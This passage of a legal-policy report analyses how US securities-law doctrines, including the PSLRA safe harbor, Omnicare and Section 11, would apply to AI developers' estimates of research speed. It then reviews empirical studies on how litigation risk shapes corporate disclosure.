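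American Express's warning was worse than Baxter's. The company essentially told investors that its bond portfolio could lose more money if the portfolio deteriorated, and it kept the same wording after executives received bad news about defaults.

Under these tests, a developer that forecast a doubling of its research speed would get little protection from a warning that "AI is a fast-moving field and results may vary". A better warning might explain that the forecast assumes a delivery of chips in March and that half of researchers' time goes to work that current models do badly. If the chips were late, the developer would need to update the warning when it repeated the forecast in April.

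A developer relying on the safe harbor would not have to publish an interval. Easterbrook thought Baxter could have helped investors by saying that growth might fall anywhere between 8% and 18% and giving the probability that it would be under 10%. Baxter "surely had developed internally some estimate of likely variance", but the act did not require the company to reveal it. Easterbrook reasoned that disclosing detailed assumptions can help competitors, and that complicated requirements would lead companies to say nothing.

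Those reasons are weaker for a confidential report that the law requires, and officials would need the interval to decide how much to rely on the figure.

### A license to lie?

The most disputed question about the safe harbor is whether meaningful warnings protect a forecast that its maker knew to be false. Critics call such protection a license to lie. Ivax's investors wanted to add to their complaint public filings that they said showed the company knew in September 1996 that it would need the writedown. Cox held that the filings would make no difference, because once a forecast has meaningful warnings, "the defendants' state of mind is irrelevant".

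The argument for Cox's reading starts from the word "or", which Congress put between the first two routes and the third. According to Paul, Weiss (2010), the Second Circuit also treated the routes as alternatives in *Slayton* because the provision "is written in the disjunctive". The congressional report that accompanied the act supports this reading too, because it instructed courts applying the first route to consider only the warnings, not the speaker's state of mind.

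If actual knowledge also defeated the first route, that route would be redundant, because the third already protects every forecast whose maker did not know it was false. Companies would then gain almost nothing by writing warnings, which Congress presumably meant to have some effect.

Critics reply that a warning cannot be "meaningful" if the speaker leaves out the fact that matters most. The SEC made this argument when Ivax's investors asked for a rehearing, objecting that a warning should not protect a company that knowingly omitted a fact so important that it "dwarfs" the factors it listed. In its order denying the rehearing, *Harris v. Ivax Corporation* (2000), the Eleventh Circuit noted that nobody had made this argument earlier, so it had not considered it. Critics add that Congress wanted to encourage forecasts because they inform investors, and a forecast that its maker disbelieves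 misleads them.

The SEC's argument is persuasive where the speaker knows of a particular cause of failure. If a developer forecasts a doubling and warns that a chip shortage "could" slow its research, when it knows its supplier has already canceled the order, the warning is misleading. But a developer with no hidden bad news might list every important risk accurately and then forecast a multiplier of 4.0, although its own best estimate is 2.5. The first route, as the act words it, seems to protect this developer because its warnings are accurate, though that result is unattractive.

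Courts have not settled the dispute. The Second, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits treat the routes as alternatives, while the Fifth Circuit, in *Lormand v. US Unwired* (2009), refused protection to executives who allegedly knew their statements were misleading. Some courts take a middle position and compare the warnings with what had already happened. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC held in a case against Harman, an electronics company, that a warning is not meaningful if existing facts make it misleading. The *Slayton* court suggested that Congress might clarify whether a company can omit a major risk it knows about, but Congress has not done so.

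### Forecasts mixed with facts

Companies usually justify a forecast with claims about the present. Ivax's September press release listed five factors that would affect its third quarter. Three were facts it had already observed, such as the bankruptcy of a customer that owed it $16 million, and two were predictions. The investors complained that the list omitted the writedown, but they didn't dispute any of the five factors. Cox treated the whole list as forward-looking, reasoning that executives would otherwise leave the facts out of their explanations. But if the claim about the bankruptcy had been false, the safe harbor would not have covered it.

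The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, took a stricter approach in *In re Quality Systems* (2017). Executives at Quality Systems, which sold software to medical practices, forecast strong growth and told investors that the number of prospective sales was steady or growing. The investors who sued alleged that it was falling. The court held that the safe harbor did not cover the claim about current prospective sales, even though that claim supported a forecast. It also doubted that any warning could protect a forecast based on a false statement of fact, unless the company admitted that the statement was false.

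The Funko case went further, because the court found that the warnings themselves contained a claim about the present. In 2022 Funko repeatedly told investors that if demand fell short, it "could have excess inventory". According to the complaint, the company already had 300 to 500 shipping containers of figurines in the parking lot of its Arizona warehouse and was 50 days behind on orders. The court held that a warning about what might happen implies that it has not happened yet. The safe harbor does not protect that implied claim, so the investors did not have to show actual knowledge. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true.

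Funko did win on a real forecast. In September 2022 its chief financial officer said the company would not need more distribution capacity for about 12 months, but within two weeks it was renting space in another company's warehouse. The complaint did not contain enough to suggest that the officer knew the forecast was wrong.

Jenkins (2026), in *Forward-Looking Statements*, relays another securities blog's concern that the court's logic could "essentially gut" the safe harbor. Almost every lawsuit over a forecast alleges that the company hid a present fact that undermined the forecast, so investors could often present their complaint as one about the present. The danger seems real, but the ruling on the warehouse forecast suggests that the court will not accept every such attempt. The Sixth Circuit has taken the opposite view of companies' warnings, holding that they imply nothing about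 the present. The Supreme Court agreed in 2024 to consider a similar case against Facebook, but then dismissed it without deciding the question.

Several AI developers have their headquarters in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. A listed developer might warn that its safety work "could" fall behind if AI began to speed up its research. If its own studies showed that this had already happened, the Ninth Circuit might treat the warning as a false statement about the present.

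### Two sentences about research speed

If a listed developer tells investors, "AI doubled our research speed last quarter," the safe harbor does not apply, because the claim is about the past. The developer might use Cox's reasoning to argue that only a later study could show whether the claim was true. But Cox was about claims that depend on how a business performs in the future. A later study would only produce better evidence about a quarter that is already over.

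The developer would still have some protection, because investors would have to prove at least deliberate recklessness. If it had run a planned study and believed the result, it should win even if a later study gave 3.0. Writing "we estimate" would also help, because courts have separate rules for statements of opinion.

"We expect AI to double it next year" is clearly about the future, but research speed is not a financial item like revenue. The developer would have to fit the sentence into another category, such as management's objectives for future operations, and probably could. In a 2021 case against Tesla, the Ninth Circuit treated the company's goal of building 5,000 Model 3 cars a week as a protected objective. The sentence might also count as an assumption behind a revenue forecast.

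If investors sued over each sentence and could prove the other elements of fraud, the likely results would be as follows.

| What the developer did | "AI doubled our research speed last quarter" | "We expect AI to double it next year" |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on a careful study that later proved wrong | Not liable | Not liable |
| Believed the claim, but ignored an obvious risk that it was false | Could be liable | Not liable |
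| Knew the claim was false and gave no warnings | Liable | Liable |
| Knew the claim was false and gave specific, accurate warnings | Liable | Depends on the court |

The higher standard for statements about the past, in the second row, is hard to justify for this kind of figure. It makes sense for last quarter's sales, which a company can look up. But no record contains last quarter's multiplier, and an estimate of it may be almost as uncertain as a forecast. A developer that wanted to avoid liability could talk only about next year, although last quarter's figure would usually be more useful.

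Putting both claims in one sentence would not solve this. If the developer said "AI doubled our research speed last quarter, so we expect it to do so again next year", a court that followed *Quality Systems* would examine the first half separately. If that half was false, the forecast might lose its protection too.

### Borrowing the model for government reports

If a legislature copied the PSLRA's safe harbor into a reporting law for AI developers, it would not protect them from government regulators. The harbor applies only "in any private action", meaning a lawsuit by investors or other private parties, so the SEC can still bring its own case over a misleading forecast. For a developer making a filing like the one ARI proposes, the main threat would be a case brought by a government regulator.

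The safe harbor also excludes forecasts in financial statements prepared under standard accounting rules, and forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public. The second exclusion applies to forecasts in Anthropic's registration statement of October 2026. Even without that exclusion, the harbor would not cover the statement's figures on code output, because they describe the past. The harbor also creates no duty to update a forecast, which would fit poorly with ARI's proposal that developers report material changes within days.

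Rule 175 would be easier to adapt. It can cover forecasts in a company's first registration statement, and it isn't limited to private lawsuits, because a forecast that meets its conditions does not count as fraudulent under the Securities Act or its rules. A legislature could add estimates of research speed, much as the SEC added the value of oil and gas reserves. But Rule 175, unlike ARI's standard, would not protect developers who make an honest guess. It would also bring back the uncertainty that Congress tried to reduce in 1995.

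Warnings are also likely to be less useful to a regulator than to investors. Professional investors can respond to a warning by paying less for the shares, and Easterbrook relied on this when he decided that Baxter's written warnings also covered its executives' spoken forecasts. A regulator has no price to adjust and must decide whether to act. If an official must begin inspections at a multiplier of 2.5 and a developer reports 2.0 with five paragraphs of warnings, a probability that the true multiplier is above 2.5 would help the official more than the warnings.

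The safe harbor was still in the code in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*. On May 19, the SEC made two proposals to change related rules, which the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) called arguably the most substantial overhaul of share offerings and company reporting in a generation. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026) explains that the proposals would widen some safe harbors for "gun-jumping", which means promoting shares before the law allows it. Those safe harbors affect when a company may speak, not whether it is liable for a forecast that proves wrong.

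SEC chairman Paul Atkins has questioned the long lists of risks in companies' annual reports. According to Cooley's *SEC Chairman Atkins Talks “Risk Factors” Reform*, he asked whether the lists mainly tell investors what worries managers or mainly give companies a defense in court, and he raised the idea of a common set of risks for companies to draw on. A common set would shorten the reports. But courts call a warning that suits every company boilerplate, so a company relying on warnings to protect a particular forecast would still have to write its own.

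## Estimates as opinions in share offerings: the Omnicare decision

When a company first sells shares to the public, the 1995 safe harbor does not protect its forecasts, and investors can sue under a much harsher rule, Section 11 of the *Securities Act of 1933*. Section 11 governs the registration statement that the company files before the sale. If that document "contained an untrue statement of material fact", or left out a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled, people who bought the shares can sue for their losses. The company is strictly liable, so it cannot defend itself by proving that it was honest and careful.

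### Who is liable for an innocent mistake

In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called the company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Investors usually don't have to show that they read the false statement. They can recover the difference between what they paid, up to the offering price, and what the shares were worth when they sued. The company can reduce that sum by proving that something else caused part of the fall in value.

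Vedder Price's *U.S. Supreme Court's Long-Awaited Omnicare Decision* notes that buyers can also sue others, including the directors, the executives who sign the document, the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares), and any expert who agreed to be named as having certified part of it. Unlike the company, these defendants can avoid liability by proving due diligence, which means that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement when the document took effect. Their liability is close to liability for negligence, except that they have to prove their own care.

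The leading case on the defense is *Escott v. BarChris Construction* (1968), about a builder of bowling alleys that had overstated its sales and profits. One director had joined the board about a month before the offering and had taken the managers' word for the figures. The court held that being new was no excuse. The underwriters also lost because, although they had asked the managers sensible questions, they had not checked the answers against the company's contracts and minutes.

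Suppose an AI developer puts an AI research multiplier of 2.0 in its registration statement. A board member who wanted to use the due diligence defense would have to do more than ask the research director whether the figure was right, and might have to read the study and find out what other methods had shown. The defense is easier if an outside expert certifies the figure, because board members then need only show that they did not believe it was wrong and had no reasonable grounds to believe so. But the expert becomes liable as well, so an evaluator such as METR would have a good reason to refuse to be named.

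### What the Supreme Court decided

Omnicare was the largest provider of pharmacy services to American nursing-home residents. When it sold shares in 2005, it told investors that it believed its contracts complied with federal and state law. Among its caveats, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund*, it mentioned that states had taken action against drug manufacturers for offering payments to pharmacies that dispensed their products. The federal government later accused Omnicare of taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued under section 11. They alleged only that the company's opinion was wrong, not that anyone at Omnicare had doubted it.

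The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, thought that was enough. Troutman's *In Omnicare, Supreme Court Draws Distinction Between Factual Misstatements and Factual Omissions* explains that, under this ruling, a company could be liable for an opinion that later proved false even if it had believed the opinion at the time. Writing "our best estimate is 2.0" instead of "the multiplier was 2.0" would therefore have given a developer no extra protection.

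The Supreme Court vacated that ruling in March 2015. Justice Kagan wrote for seven members of the Court, and the other two agreed with the result (Willamette Law Online, *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council Constr. Industry Pension Fund*, 2015). Kagan imagined a chief executive who says that the company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, not knowing that a competitor has just launched a sharper one. That claim is false. But if the executive says "I believe" they have the highest resolution, the sentence is true, because the executive really holds that belief. Listeners also learn that the executive is not certain. A sincere opinion is therefore not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong.

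### How an opinion can still create liability

Cleary Gottlieb's *In Omnicare, Supreme Court Clarifies the Scope of Liability* (2015) identifies three ways a company can be liable for an opinion: the speaker did not hold it, it came with an untrue supporting fact, or the speaker left out facts about its basis that investors needed.

The rule on insincere opinions builds on *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a case under a different securities law. A holding company that owned 85% of a Virginia bank wanted to buy out the other shareholders for $42 a share. The bank's directors urged them to accept, calling the price "high". One shareholder, Sandberg, sued, claiming that the directors did not believe this and had supported the deal to keep their seats on the board. The Supreme Court held that directors can be liable for a statement like this one. "High" may sound like a matter of taste,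 but investors expect directors to have reasons for saying it, and evidence about the bank's assets and prospects can show whether those reasons are any good. (Sandberg lost anyway, because the holding company had enough votes to approve the deal alone.)

The Court added that disbelief is not enough by itself; the opinion must also be wrong about its subject. If a developer claimed a research multiplier of 2.0 while privately believing it was 1.2, investors might have to prove both that the developer held that private belief and that 2.0 was too high. The second would be hard to prove, because nobody can look up the true figure and the company could probably find an expert to defend 2.0.

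A supporting fact is easier to disprove. Kagan's executive might say, "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution because we use a patented technology that our competitors lack." If the company has no such technology, the sentence contains a false statement of fact, even if the executive sincerely holds the belief. Likewise, a developer might write, "We estimate a multiplier of 2.0, based on timing 400 research tasks." If its staff timed only 40, the company is strictly liable for the false figure, even if it was a typing mistake, provided the difference is material.

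Kagan illustrated liability for omissions with the sentence "We believe our conduct is lawful." Investors would assume that a company had made some serious inquiry before putting this in a registration statement. If it had not consulted a lawyer, or knew that the federal government took the opposite view, the sentence could mislead them even though the company believed it. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a company can be liable if it omitted material facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would understand from the opinion. Investors do not have to prove intent to deceive, as the Court stated in a passage quoted in SEC Actions' *Omnicare*.

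A company need not disclose every fact that cuts against its opinion. If six senior lawyers approved the company's conduct and one junior lawyer had doubts, omitting those doubts would not necessarily mislead investors. The pension funds alleged that a lawyer had warned Omnicare about one of its contracts. The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether the alleged warning was important enough that omitting it would mislead investors.

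### When a number is an opinion

The opinion in Omnicare was a legal judgment expressed in words. The Second Circuit had already treated some numbers as opinions in *Fait v. Regions Financial* (2011), even though a number looks more like a fact. Regions, a bank, had bought its rival AmSouth and recorded billions of dollars of goodwill from the purchase. It used accounts that included this goodwill in a registration statement for securities it sold in 2008. In January 2009 it wrote off about $6 billion of goodwill and announced much larger provisions for bad loans. Investors sued under section 11, arguing that the earlier figures had been false.

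The court ruled for the bank. The investors could not point to an objective standard for the goodwill, such as a market price, and its value depended on the managers' choice of method and assumptions. The reserve for bad loans depended on the managers' judgment of how many borrowers would repay. Both figures were therefore opinions, even though they appeared in the accounts as ordinary numbers. To win, the investors had to show that the managers had not believed the figures, which the investors had not alleged.

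Like goodwill, a research-speed multiplier has no market price, and it varies at least as much with the method used to estimate it. A developer that wrote "AI doubled our research speed" could cite *Fait* to argue that any such figure is obviously an estimate, but adding "we estimate" would be safer and takes almost no effort. Experienced readers of accounts know that goodwill involves judgment, whereas many readers would assume that a company claiming to have doubled its research speed had measured the change.

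*Fait* also protects companies less than it used to. The Second Circuit acknowledged in *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016) that, after Omnicare, investors can win without proving that a company disbelieved its own opinion if the company omitted important facts about the basis for that opinion. *Fait* never covered figures that a company can count, such as its headcount or the cash in its accounts.

A number can still be disproved when it is called an opinion. In *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. Nomura* (2015), a trial judge considered whether appraisers had overvalued houses whose mortgages backed a set of securities. The agency's expert revalued the houses years later with a statistical model. The judge accepted the model's results, along with evidence about how the appraisers had worked, and found that many appraisals were inflated and that the appraisers had not believed them. An appeals court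 later upheld the judgment on other grounds. If the developer estimated the multiplier at 2.0 and a study a year later put it at 3.0, the study could serve as similar evidence against the estimate, though it would be weak evidence of what the developer had believed at the time.

### Wording a multiplier of 2.0

A developer could use these decisions to write a fairly safe sentence about its research speed. It might tell investors:

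*We estimate that AI made our research about twice as fast last quarter as it would have been without AI but with the same computing power. The estimate comes from a study of how our researchers spent their time and from assumptions about how much progress depends on their work. We think there is a 90% chance that the true figure is between 1.2 and 3.3.*

If a better study later gave 1.3, this developer would have a strong defense because it described the figure as an estimate, defined the comparison, and told investors the method and the uncertainty. Each factual detail would have to be true, so the developer should not mention a study of researchers' time unless it had carried one out.

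If another internal team had already obtained 3.0 from a serious study, the developer should disclose that too. A 3.0 in one engineer's spreadsheet is more like the junior lawyer's doubts, and the developer could probably leave it out. The developer should also disclose a disagreement with an outside evaluator who had seen the evidence, since investors would want to know about it, much as they would want to know the government's view of a company's legal position.

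Publishing only the most convenient of five results would be riskier under Omnicare than under ARI's proposal. "One method gives 2.9" might be literally true, but investors would reasonably assume that the company had no reason to prefer a much lower figure, so leaving out the other four results could make the company liable.

Two managers who guessed 2.0 might also be safe, provided the company told investors that the figure was a guess and that nobody had studied the question. The company faces liability when it lets investors assume that more work went into the number than actually did. Few companies would want to print such a disclosure in a document meant to sell shares, so most would either do the study or drop the figure.

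Section 11 also mainly discourages developers selling shares from overstating their multipliers. Investors sue when the share price falls, and they would rarely complain that research was going faster than the company had told them. A government worried about safety, however, would mostly want to prevent understatement. Investors might sue over an understated multiplier if the true figure were so high that it would force the company to delay products or spend heavily on precautions.

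### The legal position of Anthropic's filing

Section 11 covers Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the SEC on October 26. Anthropic warned on the cover that the preliminary prospectus was "not complete and may be changed", and it filed amendments on November 2 and November 10. Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC had declared the registration statement effective on November 18, the day the company set a price of $83 a share. Liability under section 11 depends on the contents of the document when it took effect, so the company had 23 days to correct anything in the October version. The SEC did not certify the figures by declaring the statement effective. Anthropic stated on the cover page that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, and that it is a crime to claim otherwise.

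Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the offering had closed with the sale of 1.127 billion shares. Buyers cannot recover more than the offering price, so the theoretical maximum liability is about $93.5 billion. A real award would be far smaller, but if a false statement caused the shares to fall to $78, and every buyer still held them and sued, the damages would still be about $5.6 billion. By comparison, California can seek at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

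Several laws with different fault standards apply to the filing:

| Rule | Who can be liable | Fault standard |
|---|---|---|
| Section 11 | Anthropic | None |
| Section 11 | Directors, executives who signed, underwriters | Negligence, but they must prove that they were careful |
| Section 12(a)(2), on prospectuses and spoken sales pitches | Those who sold the shares | Negligence, but they must prove that they were careful |
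| Section 17(a)(2) and (3), in cases brought by the SEC | Anyone who broke these rules in selling the shares | Negligence |
| Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud | Whoever made the statement | At least recklessness |

Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reported that Anthropic's October filing stated as fact that Claude had written 90% of the company's code in September and that code per engineer had risen 45-fold. Omnicare's protection for opinions does not cover claims worded this way. If someone had miscounted and the true share was 70%, Anthropic could be liable even if nobody had been careless.

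Whether the count was right depends on what Anthropic was counting. Montoro pointed out that the prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a group of changes. Suppose staff and AI make 1,000 changes to the code. AI writes 600 of them, at 230 lines each, and people write 400, at 30 lines each. AI has then written 92% of the lines but only 60% of the changes. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who took the 92% to mean changes could argue that publishing it without a definition was misleading. The prospectus also does not make clear how much of the AI's code was used without human editing. Anthropic did warn that several of its operating metrics came from internal systems and that no outsider had verified them, but this warning does not turn a count into an opinion.

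Investors would also have to show that the error was material. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the company's core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and noted its claim that it would otherwise lose to rivals. An investor could therefore reasonably care how much of the work AI does, though the difference between 90% and 88% would hardly affect the share price.

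Anthropic worded its claim about research speed differently. In the amendment of November 2, it told investors that it might imminently meet its safety policy's threshold of doubled progress, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). It said it based this view on internal estimates and expectations about future models. It also warned that the data it uses to judge the pace arrive late, so it might not recognize a sharp acceleration until afterwards. Eight days later, the company announced it had determined that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

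This is the closest real example to the research director's 2.0. The determination is an opinion, and partly a forecast. As Zinner points out, Anthropic had said in a report dated one day earlier that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". If Anthropic had told investors only that it had met the threshold, they might have concluded that existing models had already doubled the pace of progress. The explanation about future models prevents most of that misunderstanding, so an investor would probably struggle to show that the opinion was misleading, unless internal documents showed that Anthropic did not believe it.

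Rule 175 and a doctrine that judges developed before 1995 for forecasts with specific warnings may also protect the forecasting part, but neither would protect the code figures.

### Can "we believe" protect any figure?

Omnicare argued that investors should be able to sue over an opinion only if the company did not hold it or had attached a false fact to it. Under that rule, it seems a company could escape strict liability for any doubtful number by putting "we believe" in front of it. Kagan replied that such "magic words" can come before almost any conclusion, and that the resulting sentence can still mislead. This was the Court's main reason for also allowing claims over omissions.

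The reply works well for recorded facts. Suppose a company writes, "We believe that AI wrote over 90% of our code." Investors will assume that it has checked its own logs. If it hasn't checked, it has left out an important fact about the basis for its belief. If it has checked and the logs show 70%, it does not believe what it wrote. The words "we believe" protect the company only if it checked and made an honest mistake.

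Justice Kagan conceded that identifying the omitted facts that make an opinion misleading is "no small task" for investors, who usually cannot see internal documents before they sue. A developer that privately had five estimates and published one might never be sued over the other four, because no outsider would know about them.

A company can win even after the facts it omitted become public. In the *Sanofi* case, investors sued over the company's optimism that American regulators would approve its multiple sclerosis drug Lemtrada. Sanofi had not disclosed that the regulators had repeatedly criticized the design of its trials. When the criticism became public, securities tied to the drug lost more than 60% of their value. The Second Circuit still ruled for Sanofi because the investors were sophisticated, could see how Sanofi had designed the trials, and should have expected some criticism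 during a long conversation with regulators. A developer could similarly argue that everyone in the field knows that estimates of research speed conflict.

Justice Scalia, one of the two justices who did not join Kagan's opinion, thought that people who hear an opinion assume only that the speaker considers its basis adequate, not that the basis would satisfy a court. He objected that the majority's test lets judges decide afterwards how much investigation a company should have done, which makes liability less predictable for an honest speaker. Kagan answered that a company can avoid the problem by disclosing its basis or by making clear "the real tentativeness of its belief". A developer that already has an interval can easily follow this advice, and a regulator who received the underlying studies along with the figure could check whether the developer had done so.

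## What companies disclosed when liability was loosened or tightened

Congress passed the 1995 safe harbor because it believed that companies publish fewer forecasts when they fear lawsuits. Researchers have since tested this belief by comparing what companies published before and after a change in the law. Their results conflict, partly because investors can sue a company both for a forecast that proves wrong and for failing to warn them of bad news.

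### Technology companies after the 1995 act

*The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) studied 523 companies that made computers, software or drugs. After the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, more of these companies forecast their sales or earnings, and the average number of forecasts per company rose. The increase was larger at companies with a higher risk of being sued, as one would expect if the act caused it. The size and direction of forecast errors did not change significantly, although critics had feared that executives would exaggerate once they had legal protection.

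Stanford Business School (1998) described an earlier draft of the study, based on 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996. Most of the increase in forecasts came from long-range forecasts of good news and short-range forecasts of bad news. Companies also gave more detail after the act, including narrower ranges for expected sales and earnings. Investors learn more from a range of $1.00 to $1.10 a share than from a range of $0.80 to $1.30, if the company has good grounds for the narrower range.

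The main weakness is that every listed company gained the protection at the same time, which left no unprotected group for comparison. The mid-1990s were also boom years for technology, so companies with volatile share prices, which are more likely to face lawsuits, may have had more to tell investors in 1996 for reasons unrelated to the act.

The SEC's lawyers, by contrast, judged in the *Report to the President and the Congress on the First Year* (1997) that the quality and quantity of forward-looking disclosure had "not significantly improved". Companies told the SEC that they were waiting for courts to explain what made a warning "meaningful", and that they still feared lawsuits under state law. No court had yet ruled on whether a warning was adequate under the act.

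The two findings are compatible because the SEC relied on conversations and a review of filings from companies in general, while Johnson and colleagues counted forecasts in industries where lawsuits were a particular worry. The companies' complaint still matters for drafting a safe harbor for AI developers. If the conditions are unclear, cautious companies may ignore the protection until a court has explained them.

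### State laws that made shareholder suits harder

States changed their laws at different times, which allows a better comparison. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue a company's managers on the company's behalf. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states began requiring shareholders to ask the board of directors to sue before filing a derivative suit themselves. Boards usually refuse, because most of their members would be defendants.

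Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, compared companies incorporated in states that had this rule with those incorporated elsewhere, using 30,873 annual observations from 1998 to 2007. Their main measure of forecasting rose by about 12% after a state adopted the rule, which they translate into about 29% more forecasts at the average company. The forecast ranges also narrowed.

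Managers did not seem to use their new freedom mainly to exaggerate. Forecasts that turned out more than 10% too high became more common, but those more than 10% too low increased by a similar amount. Both would rise if companies simply made more forecasts.

The increase was concentrated in industries with volatile sales or profits and was close to zero in stable ones. This fits the theory that managers withhold uncertain figures because a court might later call them misleading. An AI research multiplier is at least as uncertain as most earnings forecasts, so the theory, if right, should apply strongly to AI developers.

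But the result depends on the last five of the 23 states to adopt the rule: Hawaii, Iowa, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and South Dakota. The forecast data begin in 1998, and the other 18 states already had the rule by the end of that year. Massachusetts supplied 671 of the 904 observations from the five states, so the study mostly compares Massachusetts companies with companies elsewhere around 2004. Bourveau and colleagues repeated their analysis without several groups of companies, including those from Pennsylvania, but they kept Massachusetts in the sample each time.

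Forecasts may also have increased because shareholders who found it harder to sue demanded more information so that they could watch managers in other ways. The increase was largest at companies whose big investors were dispersed, and Bourveau and colleagues thought shareholders' demand for information might matter more than managers' reduced fear of lawsuits. That demand would have no obvious counterpart under a law on reports to a regulator.

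Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection in *The need to validate exogenous shocks*. Bourveau and colleagues had relied on Ian Appel's earlier finding that the state rules cut derivative lawsuits by a third. Donelson and colleagues found that the rules had no meaningful effect on the number of such lawsuits between 1996 and 2015, and found no evidence that they affected voluntary disclosure. Managers might have felt safer even if they were not, but the 12% figure should still count as weak evidence.

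### After a lawsuit

*Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2008) compared what companies told investors before and after being sued over their disclosures. It covered 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005.

Companies became less likely to publish an earnings forecast or to hold a conference call about earnings. The forecasts they still made covered shorter periods, included numbers less often, and gave wider ranges when they did. These forecasts were as accurate as before, so the companies seem to have known about as much and told investors less. Investors then got bigger surprises when companies announced their actual results.

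This happened even though all the lawsuits came after the 1995 act. Its safe harbor may help a company win in court, but a company that has been sued may still decide that forecasting isn't worth the trouble.

Sued companies are not typical, however. Most had just had a sharp fall in their share price, and a company in trouble might disclose less even if nobody sued it. Rogers and Van Buskirk allowed for changes of chief executive, investors' demand for information and economy-wide trends, but they could not assign lawsuits at random. A response, *Discussion of ‘shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior’* (2009), accepted that disclosure had become scarcer and less precise, but questioned what this showed about managers' reasons.

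A wider range can also be better than a narrower one. The research director's honest interval for the multiplier is 1.2 to 3.3. Under a lenient law, the director might report "1.8 to 2.2", which would be more precise but more misleading. Fear of a lawsuit might instead lead the director to report "1 to 6", which would be nearly useless. Detecting either problem requires checking how often the true value falls inside the reported range, as well as how wide the range is.

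### Fewer lawsuits, fewer warnings

In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, made it harder for investors to bring securities fraud cases. Houston, Lin and colleagues found in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* that companies in its territory then published fewer forecasts, the opposite of what one would expect if fear of lawsuits suppresses them.

The study compared 467 companies in the Ninth Circuit with 467 similar companies elsewhere, over the four years before and after the ruling, according to the American Accounting Association. The trade publication CFO Dive reported that the two groups had been equally likely to forecast their earnings before the ruling, and that Ninth Circuit companies were 6% less likely to do so afterwards. Three years after the ruling, they issued an average of 2.5 forecasts a year, compared with 3.5 elsewhere.

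Most of the missing forecasts were of bad news. A company that expects a poor quarter can protect itself from lawsuits by warning investors early, because fewer of them can then claim they bought shares without knowing about it. When lawsuits are less likely, managers have less reason to volunteer the warning.

Technology shares collapsed in the period after the ruling, which hit California hard, and matching companies by size and past behavior may not fully account for that. But Houston and colleagues also studied later legal changes, and when one of these made lawsuits easier again, Ninth Circuit companies became more likely to issue forecasts. A technology crash cannot easily explain movements in both directions. Dong and Zhang (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Corporate Voluntary Disclosure*, likewise used two legal changes with opposite effects on Ninth Circuit companies, and found that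 the quantity and quality of voluntary disclosure rose and fell with the risk of lawsuits.

Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues found in *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures* that Ninth Circuit companies' financial disclosures became significantly easier to read after the ruling. The ruling may therefore have led companies to volunteer fewer warnings but write more clearly.

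| What changed | Study | Forecasts or other voluntary disclosure | Precision, accuracy or quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1995 act protected forecasts | Johnson and colleagues | More | Accuracy about the same |
| States restricted derivative lawsuits | Bourveau and colleagues | More | Narrower ranges |
| States restricted derivative lawsuits | Donelson and colleagues | No detected change | Not a main result |
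| Investors sued the company | Rogers and Van Buskirk | Less | Wider ranges, accuracy about the same |
| A court made fraud cases harder | Houston and colleagues | Less, mainly bad news | Not a main result |
| A court made fraud cases harder | Dong and Zhang | Less | Lower quality |

Robinson, Skinner and Wang attribute such conflicts to two opposing pressures. Managers will say less if they fear a lawsuit over a statement that later proves inaccurate, and more if they fear a lawsuit for hiding something. The strength of each pressure varies with the circumstances.

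Under an AI reporting law, a penalty for every wrong multiplier would only discourage developers from publishing estimates, while a penalty for failing to report a known acceleration within days would push them to disclose it promptly. The investor studies therefore suggest that a legislature should decide separately how to punish wrong figures and how to punish failures to report. They don't support a general rule that less liability brings more disclosure.

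Companies can also respond to legal risk by adding warnings. A 2007 working paper, *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, found that companies at greater risk of lawsuits used more cautionary language, updated it more from year to year, and made it more readable. Companies added warnings when their risk rose but didn't remove them when it fell. If AI developers behave the same way, long warnings might stay in their reports even after a legislature softened a harsh liability rule.

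### What SPACs did with their protection

The best-known evidence on the harms of lenient liability rules comes from special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs). A SPAC is a listed shell company that raises money from the public and then merges with a private company, which becomes listed. The 1995 safe harbor excludes initial public offerings, but lawyers generally assumed that it covered forecasts made in these mergers. A private company could therefore publish forecasts at much less legal risk by going public through a SPAC than through an initial public offering.

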